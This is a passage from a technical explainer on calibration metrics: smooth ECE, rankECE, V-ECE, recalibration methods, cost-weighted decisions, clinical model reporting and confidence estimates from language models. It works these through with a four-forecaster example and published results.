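Smooth ECE is built to track the distance from calibration, which is the distance to the nearest calibrated forecaster. In the running example, Forecasters 1 and 2 are the only calibrated forecasters who state one number per type. Forecaster 3 is 0.1 away from Forecaster 1 and 0.3 away from Forecaster 2, so its distance from calibration is 0.1. Forecaster 4's distance is 0.4. In both cases the nearest calibrated forecaster is Forecaster 1, the uninformative one.

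Smooth calibration error, a related measure, illustrates a drawback of these measures, because it can be much smaller than the true calibration error. Both errors can be defined by giving each stated probability S a weight w(S) between −1 and 1 and averaging w(S)(Y − S) over the population. The true calibration error is the largest average that any choice of weights can reach. The smooth calibration error is the largest average when the weights at any two stated probabilities can differ by no more than the probabilities do. For Forecaster 3, the true calibration error is 0.3, reached with weights of 1 at 0.6 and −1 at 0.4. Under the restriction, the two weights can differ by only 0.2, so the smooth calibration error is 0.03.

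A low value on a smoothed measure means that a small change to the forecasts would make them calibrated, but the observed frequencies may still be far from the stated probabilities.

### Adding up the differences

Cumulative plots avoid both bins and smoothing. We sort the cases by stated probability and plot the running total of Y − S, divided by the number of cases. The slope over any stretch is the average gap between observed frequency and stated probability there, so a calibrated model gives a roughly flat line. Forecaster 3's line has a slope of −0.3 over the type B cases, where it falls to −0.15, and it climbs back to 0 over the type A cases.

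One can summarise the plot by its largest distance from zero, as in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or by the difference between its highest and lowest points. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend such measures because they don't require choosing bins. For a calibrated model, the line's random deviations from zero shrink like 1/√n.

The plot shows errors very well when they keep the same sign over a long stretch. In the example with 0.62 and 0.68, the line rises to 0.04 and returns to 0. But when the gap keeps changing sign over short distances, the line stays close to zero, however large the gaps are. The summary number is also on a different scale from ECE. For Forecaster 3 it is 0.15, half the true calibration error.

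### RankECE

Chatterjee and Barber sort the cases too, but multiply the residuals of neighbours instead of adding them up:

rankECE = (1/n) × Σ_i (Y_i − S_i)(Y_{i+1} − S_{i+1})

To see why this measures calibration, take two independent cases with the same stated probability S. Each residual has mean C − S. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so

E[(Y − S)(Y′ − S) | S] = (C − S)²

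This is the squared gap, with nothing added for noise. Squaring a single case's residual would give the Brier score, which includes noise because the noise in an outcome is perfectly correlated with itself. Multiplying the residuals of two different cases removes that noise.

Forecaster 3 states 0.6 for type A, so the residual is 0.4 with probability 0.9 and −0.6 with probability 0.1. The product of the residuals for two neighbouring type A cases is 0.16 with probability 0.81, −0.24 with probability 0.18 and 0.36 with probability 0.01. The average product is 0.09, which is 0.3². The average squared residual is 0.18, which is Forecaster 3's Brier score.

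In practice, neighbours have slightly different stated probabilities, and the method assumes that the gap barely changes from one to the next. Where the gap changes sign between neighbours, the product tends to be negative and lowers the estimate. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the expected value of rankECE is between zero and the true squared error. With at least four cases, this expected value is zero only if the model is calibrated. When several cases share a stated probability, as with all four forecasters, the method averages over the possible orders of those cases.

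They compare rankECE with the squared version of binned ECE. For a calibrated model whose stated probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the binned estimate with K equal-width bins has an expected value of about K/(6n). With 20 cases per bin, this is 0.008 at every sample size, or a root-mean-square error of 9 percentage points. Using fewer bins reduces this bias but lets more overestimates and underestimates cancel within a bin. In one of their examples, the observed frequency alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the stated probability over 100 cycles, so the true squared error is 0.04. Any ten bins capture at most 0.004 of it, while rankECE on 10,000 cases averages at least 0.032. If there are many more cycles than cases, rankECE misses the error too.

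In simulations with nine calibration curves, some smooth and some rapidly oscillating, rankECE approached the true value faster than binned estimates with 10, n^(1/3), √n or n/20 bins. Chatterjee and Barber then tested four pretrained sentiment classifiers on Amazon and Yelp reviews, with samples of 100 to 10,000. The true error was unknown for these classifiers, so they used a debiased binned estimate from 50,000 reviews as the reference, although it can miss errors that cancel inside a bin. RankECE was again closer overall, but ten bins also worked well for two of the four models on the Amazon reviews.

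These comparisons average over 100 repetitions, so they show more about bias than about the noise in a single estimate. If a calibrated model's predicted probabilities are close to p, its rankECE has a standard deviation of about p(1 − p)/√n, which is 0.0041 for 1,500 cases near 0.8. The debiased estimator with 15 equal-mass bins has a standard deviation of √(2B) × p(1 − p)/n, or 0.0006, seven times smaller. RankECE in effect uses bins of two cases each, which gives it finer resolution but more noise. The debiased estimator would be better for 1,500 cases and a smooth calibration curve.

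### V-ECE

V-ECE comes from the result that calibration loss is exactly what the best recalibration would save. To estimate it, fit a recalibration function g to part of the test set and measure how much g improves the score on the rest. With the Brier score, the improvement estimates the squared calibration error. The usual absolute error isn't the calibration part of any single proper score, so Berta and colleagues let the score depend on the stated probability. For two classes, their estimate reduces to a simple average over held-out cases:

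V-ECE = average of (Y − S) where g(S) > S, and of (S − Y) where g(S) < S

For Forecaster 3, any reasonable g raises 0.6 and lowers 0.4. Each type A case then contributes Y − 0.6, and each type B case contributes 0.4 − Y. Both average 0.3, the true calibration error.

V-ECE depends only on the direction of the correction, not its size. If g moved 0.6 to 0.61 and 0.4 to 0.39, the estimate would still be 0.3, while the Brier version would recover only 0.006 of the 0.09 squared error. For the same reason, V-ECE works with isotonic regression on Forecaster 4. The flat curve at 0.5 is a poor correction, but it lies on the right side of both 0.1 and 0.9, so V-ECE gives the full 0.8 instead of 0.4.

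Where g picks the wrong side, the estimate goes down, so on average V-ECE never exceeds the true error, whereas ECE tends to be too high for well-calibrated models. This guarantee depends on evaluating g on cases not used to fit it, so the method splits the test set into five parts, fits g on four, evaluates it on the fifth, and repeats this for each part. It replaces a negative final result with 0, which can raise the average slightly above the true error for nearly calibrated models.

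The default g starts with temperature scaling and adds a correction from small decision trees. Fitting it takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 cases on a laptop, compared with a fraction of a millisecond for binned ECE. The fitted function also separates overconfidence from underconfidence, which ECE can't do because it discards the sign of the error.

To test the estimator on realistic classifiers with known calibration errors, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 176 binary classifiers on tabular data and used a separate model, TabICLv2, to learn how often the event happened at each predicted probability. They then drew new outcomes from those learned frequencies, so the frequencies were the true probabilities for the new data. The results for the absolute calibration error were as follows.

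| Estimator | Total error as a share of total true value | Median estimate ÷ truth | Estimates above the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE | 22% | 0.84 | 27% |
| ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | 28% | 1.21 | 75% |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 34% | 1.33 | 88% |
| Isotonic regression | 34% | 1.40 | 93% |
| Smooth ECE | 37% | 1.43 | 87% |
| Kernel regression | 88% | 2.20 | 97% |

The true errors were small, with a median of 0.012, so the comparison mostly tests how well each method handles noise. It is also a little unfair to smooth ECE, which estimates a different quantity. V-ECE's lead over equal-mass bins is modest, and a version that replaced the trees with a three-parameter curve did just as well.

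For the squared error, V-ECE and the debiased estimator both had a total error of 25%. The paper's main text reports a significant advantage for V-ECE here, but its detailed results show none.

The case for V-ECE is stronger with several classes, where binning the whole vector of probabilities is impractical. On 168 multiclass classifiers, its total error was 26%, against 111% for a kernel estimator, the only earlier method in the comparison. V-ECE misses any miscalibration that g fails to learn, and it recovered only about 70% of the true absolute calibration error in the median case, and 34% of the squared error.

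A more accurate estimate of calibration error doesn't always give a better ranking of models. On each binary data set, Berta and colleagues ranked eight models by estimated calibration error and compared that ranking with the true one. The average rank correlation was 0.79 for ordinary ECE with equal-width bins and 0.66 for V-ECE. A bias that all eight models share makes every estimate wrong but leaves their order unchanged. With several classes, V-ECE gave the best ranking.

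### Tests and confidence intervals

A single estimate of calibration error doesn't show whether a calibrated model could have produced it. Resampling the test cases many times is a common approach, but it measures the estimator's variance and not its bias, as Roelofs and colleagues note. A calibrated model with 1,500 predictions near 0.8 and 15 equal-mass bins has an expected ECE of 3.2%, with a standard deviation of about 0.6%. An interval based only on that standard deviation would run from about 2% to 4.4% and exclude the true value, 0.

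Simulating a calibrated model avoids this problem. We keep the stated probabilities, draw each outcome with its stated probability, and recompute the measure. Repeating this many times shows what values to expect from a calibrated model, and the bias affects the simulated and real values alike. Isotonic reliability diagrams often include a consistency band based on this principle. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes it as the range expected at each point under a calibrated forecast. Because the range is set separately for each point, a calibrated model's curve can leave the band somewhere by chance.

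RankECE has a test that requires no simulation. If the model is calibrated, then for large samples

z = √n × rankECE / √(average of S²(1 − S)²)

approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A value above 1.645 rejects calibration with a 5% false alarm rate. With only 100 cases, Forecaster 3 would typically get a z of about 3.6.

In Chatterjee and Barber's simulations, the rankECE test detected miscalibration about as often as a kernel test that multiplies the residuals of every pair of cases and gives more weight to pairs with similar stated probabilities. On 500 cases, the kernel test took 60 milliseconds and the rankECE test took 0.025 milliseconds.

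A test designed to detect every kind of miscalibration is weak at detecting any particular kind. Suppose a model's 1,500 confidences are all near 0.8 and all too high by the same amount. The rankECE test has a 50% chance of detecting this only when the excess reaches about 8 percentage points. Comparing the mean confidence with the accuracy gives the same chance of detecting an excess of 2 points, though it would miss errors that cancel out.

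Binned measures also need large test sets to detect small errors. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases with either the standard ECE or the monotonic sweep. With fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. Finding no miscalibration in a few hundred cases is therefore weak evidence that a model is calibrated.

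A confidence interval is more informative than a test because it shows how large the error could be. Sun and colleagues construct one for the squared calibration error, starting from a debiased binned estimate. As the sample grows, the estimate's random error shrinks faster for calibrated models than for miscalibrated ones, so the interval has to be valid in both cases. The interval covers only the binned error, so it does not account for miscalibration that cancels within a bin.

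### The same zero for Forecaster 1

With unlimited data, the measures in this section give the four forecasters the following values.

| Forecaster | True calibration error (V-ECE) | Squared error (debiased ECE, rankECE) | Isotonic diagram | Smooth ECE | Distance from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.4 |

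How badly Forecasters 3 and 4 score depends on the measure, but no measure separates Forecaster 1 from Forecaster 2 in the large-sample limit. The truthful two-bin measure separates them on a finite sample, but both scores approach zero as the sample grows.

Better diagrams also leave out discrimination unless they show it separately. Chidambaram and Ge redrew their comparison of recalibration methods with smooth ECE plots, in which the thickness of the curve shows how many cases have each confidence. The plots still showed that mean replacement had gone wrong, but they made it much harder to compare histogram binning with isotonic regression. That comparison depends on how much information each method preserves, which calibration error does not measure, however accurately it is estimated.

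## What recalibration repairs and what decisions gain

Recalibration corrects a model's predicted probabilities without changing the trained model. It can greatly reduce losses or change no decision at all, depending on what people use the forecasts to decide.

### Four methods

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two parameters. If f is the model's score for a case, the new probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A × f + B))

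where A and B are the values that give the lowest log loss. John Platt invented the method for support vector machines, whose scores aren't probabilities to begin with. For Forecaster 3, whose scores are 0.6 and 0.4, A ≈ −22 and B ≈ 11 give 0.9 and 0.1.

Temperature scaling has one parameter, T. If z_j is the network's raw score for class j, the new probabilities are

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

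A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 does the opposite. A temperature of about 0.18 corrects Forecaster 3. With two classes, a forecast of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature, so the method can't help a model whose every forecast is too high. In their work on early stopping, Berta and colleagues note that unbalanced data call for an added intercept.

Isotonic regression fits new probabilities g_i by minimising Σ (y_i − g_i)², with the constraint that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Histogram binning replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin. According to Perez-Lebel and colleagues, Zadrozny and Elkan introduced histogram binning in 2001 specifically to improve decisions.

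All four methods need data that the model wasn't trained on. A classifier does better on its training cases than on new ones, so a recalibration function fitted to those cases makes the probabilities too extreme. *Probability calibration*, in the user guide for the software library scikit-learn, recommends Platt scaling for small samples and isotonic regression for more than about 1,000 cases, where overfitting is less of a risk. But more data doesn't fix a curve of the wrong shape. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case with four equally common scores in which Platt scaling stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

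With exact frequencies, the methods change the forecasts for types A and B as follows.

| Method | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 3 | Forecaster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Histogram binning | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |

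Every method turns Forecaster 3 into Forecaster 2. Only Platt scaling and histogram binning can swap Forecaster 4's probabilities, because the other two methods never reverse the order of predictions.

No method improves Forecaster 1, since any function of its forecasts gives all 1,000 cases the same number. Telling the types apart takes a better model. (For the same reason, recalibration left the grouping loss of the image classifiers almost unchanged.)

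### When recalibration changes the ranking

Platt scaling leaves AUROC unchanged when A is negative, because the curve then rises strictly with the score. If A is positive, as it is for Forecaster 4, the curve reverses the ranking.

Isotonic regression and histogram binning give many cases the same probability, and these ties can change AUROC. The scikit-learn documentation treats the ties from isotonic regression as minor because they fall within the uncertainty of the predictions. That is reasonable where the data don't support the original order, but binning can also erase a real difference. With three equal-width bins, both of Forecaster 3's values fall in the middle bin, so histogram binning makes its predictions identical to Forecaster 1's.

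Temperature scaling never changes a model's top answer, because the largest raw score stays the largest. But with three or more classes, it can change which of two cases has the higher confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* gives an example with raw scores of (−2, −3, −3) for one case and (0, −0.1, −3) for another.

| | Probabilities at T = 1 | Probabilities at T = 3 |
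|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.411, 0.294, 0.294 |
| Second case | 0.512, 0.463, 0.025 | 0.428, 0.414, 0.158 |

In the first case, two other classes have moderate probabilities, and a higher temperature raises both. In the second, one class is already almost as probable as the top class and the other is very improbable, so the top probability falls less. With only two classes, there is just one alternative to the top class, and the order of the cases by top probability can't change.

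According to the same paper, such swaps should matter for very few inputs. That may hold for mild temperatures, but *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) measured a large effect at an extreme one. Dividing its networks' raw scores by about 15 lowered the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones from 0.841 to 0.789, averaged over ten training runs.

### Refine first, then calibrate

Training doesn't need to avoid miscalibration if recalibration can remove it afterward. Developers usually train a network for many epochs (passes through the training data) and keep the version with the lowest loss on a validation set. That loss is the sum of calibration loss and refinement loss. Berta and colleagues found that the two are lowest at different epochs, so the version with the lowest total is a compromise between them.

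Typically, the network learns to separate the training examples almost perfectly and becomes very confident. It is then overconfident on new examples, so its calibration loss rises, while its ability to tell classes apart may still be improving. Stopping training when the total loss is lowest gives up some of that improvement to avoid an error that one fitted parameter could correct later.

Their remedy is to apply temperature scaling after every epoch, keep the version with the lowest validation loss after scaling, and recalibrate it. They tested this with two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They trained each one ten times per data set, for 300 epochs each time. The table gives the average log loss on test images. Both columns include temperature scaling of the final model, so they differ only in the choice of epoch.

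| Network and data | Lowest validation loss | Lowest validation loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gain is about 3% on CIFAR-100, up to 4% on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, accuracy and the Brier score barely changed, so the improvement there is mostly in log loss. The gains are small but require no extra training.

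They also tried the method on 196 tabular data sets, using boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. It helped on most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 cases. Results on the smaller ones were noisy because a small validation set gives a poor estimate of the refinement loss.

A simple mathematical model shows why calibration loss and refinement loss can vary separately. Suppose each of two classes follows a bell-shaped distribution and a logistic regression tells them apart. The direction of its weight vector determines the refinement loss, and the vector's length determines how extreme the probabilities are. For any direction that is better than chance, exactly one length makes the classifier calibrated, but training doesn't guarantee that length. Temperature scaling changes only the length, so in this setting it can remove the calibration loss completely without changing the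 refinement loss.

In this model, choosing the amount of regularization by refinement loss instead of total loss lowered the final log loss by 2% in one example and by up to 25% in others. Calibration loss reaches its minimum first when most features are about equally informative, and refinement loss does when there are a few good features among many poor ones. Large models trained on their data only once tend to be roughly calibrated, but fine-tuning on a smaller data set over several epochs can make them miscalibrated.

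### A decision with unequal costs

Suppose someone has to decide in each case whether to act, for example by treating a patient. Acting when the event wouldn't have happened (a false alarm) causes a loss of 7, and failing to act when it happens (a miss) causes a loss of 3. If the true probability of the event is q, the expected loss is 7(1 − q) from acting and 3q from not acting. Acting has the lower expected loss when q is above 7 / (7 + 3) = 0.7.

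Someone who trusts Forecaster 2 acts on type A cases and not on type B cases. One in ten type A cases is a false alarm, for an average loss of 0.7 per type A case, and one in ten type B cases is a miss, for an average loss of 0.3 per type B case. The average loss over both types is 0.5. Forecasters 1 and 3 never give a probability above 0.7, so someone who trusts either of them never acts and misses every event, for an average loss of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

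With equal costs of 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the result for Forecaster 3 is very different.

| Forecaster | False alarm 7, miss 3 | Both cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.9 |

Forecaster 3's calibration error is 0.3 in both columns. At a threshold of 0.5 the error is harmless, because the stated 0.6 and the observed 0.9 lead to the same action, and so do the stated 0.4 and the observed 0.1. At a threshold of 0.7 the error matters a great deal, because a stated 0.6 falls below the threshold while the observed 0.9 is above it, so the forecast leads to the wrong action.

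Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a formula for this loss. Let t be the threshold and K the sum of the two costs. Miscalibration adds a loss of K × |C − t| in each case where S and C lie on opposite sides of t, and none in other cases. For Forecaster 3, the added loss is 10 × |0.9 − 0.7| = 2 for each type A case and 0 for each type B case. The average is 1, which is the difference between 1.5 and 0.5.

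Recalibration recovers all of that loss. They prove that no rule based only on the stated probabilities can do better than recalibrating and then using the original threshold. If C never falls as S rises, moving the threshold works equally well. For example, a user who knows Forecaster 3's record could act on every forecast of 0.6. But finding the right threshold requires the same knowledge of the calibration curve, so moving the threshold doesn't reduce the amount of data needed.

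Forecaster 1 also loses 1 compared with Forecaster 2, but recalibration recovers none of it, because the whole loss comes from giving both types the same number. The effect of such grouping on the average cost depends on the threshold as well as on the grouping loss. If a false alarm costs 19 and a miss costs 1, acting is justified only at a probability of 0.95 or higher. None of the four forecasters gives a probability that high, so they all lead to the same decisions and the same average cost of 0.5, which even perfect knowledge of the types would not reduce.

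A classifier's discrimination limits how much a decision maker can gain from using it. Calibration near the decision threshold determines how much of that gain they get if they trust its predicted probabilities.

In medicine, people often compare models by net benefit, which weighs correct treatments against unnecessary ones:

net benefit = TP − (t / (1 − t)) × FP

TP is the share of all patients who have the disease and get treatment, and FP is the share who get treatment without having the disease. At a threshold of 0.7, Forecaster 2's net benefit is 0.45 − (7/3) × 0.05 = 0.33. Forecasters 1 and 3 get 0, the same as treating nobody. Forecaster 4 gets −1, which is worse than treating everybody (−0.67). A plot of net benefit against the threshold is called a decision curve.

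Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, ask what to do when a model is probably miscalibrated but nobody knows in which direction. Suppose treating a sick patient does 19 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, so the threshold is 0.05, and a patient's stated risk is 0.04. Treatment isn't worthwhile if the model is calibrated, but it is the safer choice if the model might be wrong, because failing to treat someone whose risk is understated does more harm than an unnecessary treatment. They derive the threshold that minimises the worst possible regret for a given amount of miscalibration. In a test on predicting complications of brain injury, the adjusted threshold led to better decisions in some realistic cases.

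### What a small calibration error guarantees

A developer often doesn't know what decisions people will make with a model, and so can't check calibration at one particular threshold. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, therefore define a calibration error that covers all decisions at once. They imagine replacing every stated probability with its observed frequency and ask how much a person who trusts the forecasts would gain on average. Their calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such gain in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. They show that it is closely tied to ECE, computed here without bins:

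ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

A small ECE guarantees that nobody loses much by treating the forecasts as accurate probabilities. When the ECE is large, the loss may be anywhere in a wide range.

Using Forecaster 3's forecasts without recalibrating them can lose a person almost as much as the ECE of 0.3. Suppose the person can either take a certain 0.61 or bet for or against the event and win 1 if correct. Forecaster 3 never gives either outcome a probability above 0.6, so the person always takes the 0.61. Betting on the recalibrated forecasts would win 0.9 on average, which is 0.29 more.

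The loss is much smaller when many different forecasts are all slightly wrong. Suppose the forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9 and each is 0.1 too low, so the ECE is 0.1. A person who scores 1 point for each correct guess makes the wrong choice only when the forecast is between 0.4 and 0.5, which is one case in nine. The average loss in those cases is 0.1, so the overall loss is about 0.011. Most miscalibration is far from any given decision threshold, and Hu and Wu conclude that ECE often greatly overstates the loss from miscalibration.

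All these guarantees compare taking a forecaster's predictions at face value with making the best use of the same predictions. Forecaster 1 therefore has a CDL of 0, even though decisions based on its predictions cost three times as much as those based on Forecaster 2's in the example above.

### Guarantees that data can support

A guarantee is useful only if someone can check that it applies. Rossellini and colleagues call a calibration measure actionable if a small value ensures good decisions, and testable if a finite sample can reliably show whether the value is small. ECE is actionable but not testable for models that can output any probability. They prove that a procedure guaranteeing low ECE for every population must usually return a model with a limited number of distinct outputs. Platt scaling cannot provide this guarantee because its outputs vary continuously.

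Distance from calibration has the opposite problem. Suppose an event happens in 75% of cases, and a forecaster states slightly less than 0.75 when it is going to happen and slightly more when it isn't. These forecasts are almost identical to a constant forecast of 0.75, which is calibrated, so the distance is tiny. But a person with a threshold of 0.75 makes the wrong choice every time, even though the forecasts contain all the information needed to choose correctly.

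As a compromise, they propose cutoff calibration error:

largest value of |E[(Y − S) × 1(S in I)]| over all intervals I

The expression 1(S in I) is 1 for cases whose stated probability lies in the interval and 0 for the rest. The difference between the highest and lowest points of the cumulative plot described earlier is an estimate of this error, and it is 0.15 for Forecaster 3.

If costs are scaled so that a false alarm and a miss add up to 1, a person who trusts the forecasts loses at most twice the cutoff error compared with the best rule that acts above some threshold. For Forecaster 3, this limit is 0.3, and the actual loss in the example with costs of 7 and 3 is 0.1 on the same scale.

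The guarantee covers only rules that follow the order of the forecasts. Rossellini and colleagues defend this restriction by pointing out that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. The restriction is sensible for most models, but it excludes the swap that would correct Forecaster 4. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) shows that, with cutoff error, a guarantee against every possible rule would make the estimation error shrink more slowly, like the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root. The paper proposes another measure that avoids most of this slowdown, but users have to pass the forecasts through a simple response function before acting on them. Chatterjee and Barber argue that their rankECE is also both testable and actionable.

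Isotonic regression comes with a guarantee of its own. With n cases for fitting, the cutoff error afterwards is at most

(30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ))) / √n

with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any model and any population, but the constants are large. Ensuring an error below 0.05 with 95% probability would take about 500,000 cases. The typical error is probably far smaller, so the result is better evidence that the method works in principle than a way to certify a particular model.

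### What clinical studies report

Doctors use risk models with thresholds like these, so both calibration and discrimination matter to them, but published studies report discrimination far more often. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* reviews 28 studies of models for mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders. Eleven reported both properties, 16 reported only discrimination, and one reported neither, giving sensitivity and specificity instead.

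The pattern is similar for cancer that has spread from the bowel to the liver. According to *Clinical Prediction Models for Prognosis of Colorectal Liver Metastases*, 70 studies gave an AUROC, but 30 (42%) reported nothing on calibration and only 12 showed a decision curve. Reporting was better in *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults*, a 2026 review of models for people with diabetes. All 32 models had an AUROC, and only four studies left out calibration. For calibration, two others gave only the P value of a Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which doesn't show which risks are too high or by how much.

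Even studies with large samples can omit calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, lists a French model of in-hospital deaths based on 165,640 patients. Its developers reported an AUROC of 0.834 and a decision curve but no calibration. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* found that most earlier reviews of such models also failed to mention calibration and looked only at discrimination and classification.

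One argument for putting discrimination first is that a hospital can recalibrate a model on its own patients but can't add discrimination in the same way. The hospital may have to recalibrate anyway, since calibration often changes from one population to another. But many users have no local data to recalibrate with, and they compare the published model's risks directly with a treatment threshold.

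The ROC curve and the base rate together determine the lowest average cost that recalibrating the model could achieve at a given threshold. A reliability diagram with enough cases around that threshold shows whether users would reach that cost without recalibrating. With costs of 7 and 3, a hospital that chose Forecaster 3 for its AUROC of 0.9 and one that chose Forecaster 1 for its ECE of 0 would both have an average cost of 1.5 per patient, when 0.5 was possible.

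## Stated confidence in language models

A language model that answers a question in words doesn't automatically give a probability that the answer is right. Researchers get this probability by several methods, and two methods used on the same model can differ in both calibration and discrimination.

### Four ways to get a confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to prompt it for an answer and either a number from 0 to 100 or a label such as "fairly confident". This takes one call and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

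Token probabilities require a little more access. On a multiple-choice question, one can read off the probability the model gives each option letter. For longer answers, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compute

confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

They divide by the total probability of the valid replies in multiple-choice tasks too. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, this raised the AUROC of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, from 0.457 to 0.788. (In this section, AUROC always measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.)

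A third way is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how many answers agree. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 0.7. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that this relies on a usually unstated assumption that the model's answers vary as much as its beliefs do. If a model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, that answer gets a confidence of 1.

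Finally, one can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. What it predicts depends on its training labels. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, not whether they would be right. In half of the 24 valid tests, a simple classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe was informative.

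*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) compares three of these methods on 2,000 questions with Llama 3.2-3B, another small model.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.170 | 0.510 | 0.292 |
| Stated, after temperature scaling | 0.047 | 0.504 | 0.250 |
| Yes-or-no probability | 0.065 | 0.694 | 0.223 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.093 | 0.728 | 0.211 |

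The second row has the lowest ECE and the worst AUROC. The model was right 57.6% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.576 would have a Brier score of 0.244, slightly better than the rescaled stated confidence. Agreement has twice the ECE and is far more useful. (It also picks the majority answer, which was right 62.4% of the time, so it isn't judging quite the same answers.)

Calibration error and AUROC can favor the same method. When Matta and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,500 hard factual questions, agreement did best on both. Its root-mean-square calibration error was 0.251, compared with 0.778 for stated confidence and 0.700 for the yes-or-no probability. Its AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.559 and 0.596, respectively.

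### Deciding which answers are right

All these figures depend on marking each answer right or wrong. A program can do this for multiple-choice questions by comparing letters. Free-form answers need a judge, because "Lewis" and "Sinclair Lewis" may both be acceptable. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, a second language model extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*.

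Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic grades. The checkers agreed with 195. In the other five, the grader had rejected a correct mathematical answer because of its formatting. Rejecting correct answers makes a model look more overconfident than it is.

The prompt used to measure a model's confidence can also change its answer. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested models on exam questions translated into 16 African languages. The prompt that asked for a stated confidence and the one used for token probabilities led to the same option only 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, the two confidences are for different answers.

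### Low calibration error with little resolution

Ghosh and colleagues give the clearest case of ECE favouring the less informative signal. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of questions, three on facts and three on mathematics. To measure stated confidence, they had the model choose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and used a fixed table to convert the label into a probability. To measure agreement, they sampled ten answers per question. They calibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and question set.

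Before running the study, the researchers predicted that agreement would have the lowest ECE, but it didn't. On the pooled test questions, the three signals had ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, and the difference between the best and worst could easily be due to chance. Each signal was available for a different set of questions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on the 842 questions that had all three. The models answered 28% of these correctly.

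| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement has almost twice the ECE of stated confidence, but it also has twice the resolution and a better Brier score. In Murphy's decomposition, miscalibration adds 0.006 more to the Brier score of agreement than to that of stated confidence, while resolution subtracts 0.032 more. Perfect recalibration would lower the Brier score of stated confidence by only about 0.002, so it would still be much worse than that of agreement.

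Stated confidence has a low ECE because it stays near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 0.50 after calibration. Always stating the base rate of 0.28 would have given a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improves on that score by 15% and agreement improves on it by 28%, so neither is very informative.

The ECE of 0.037 may not reflect any real miscalibration. With 842 questions and 15 bins, sampling noise alone could give a calibrated signal an ECE of up to about 0.04. Agreement's ECE of 0.070 is too large to be explained by sampling noise alone. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that ten samples give a coarse score that is often close to 0 or 1.

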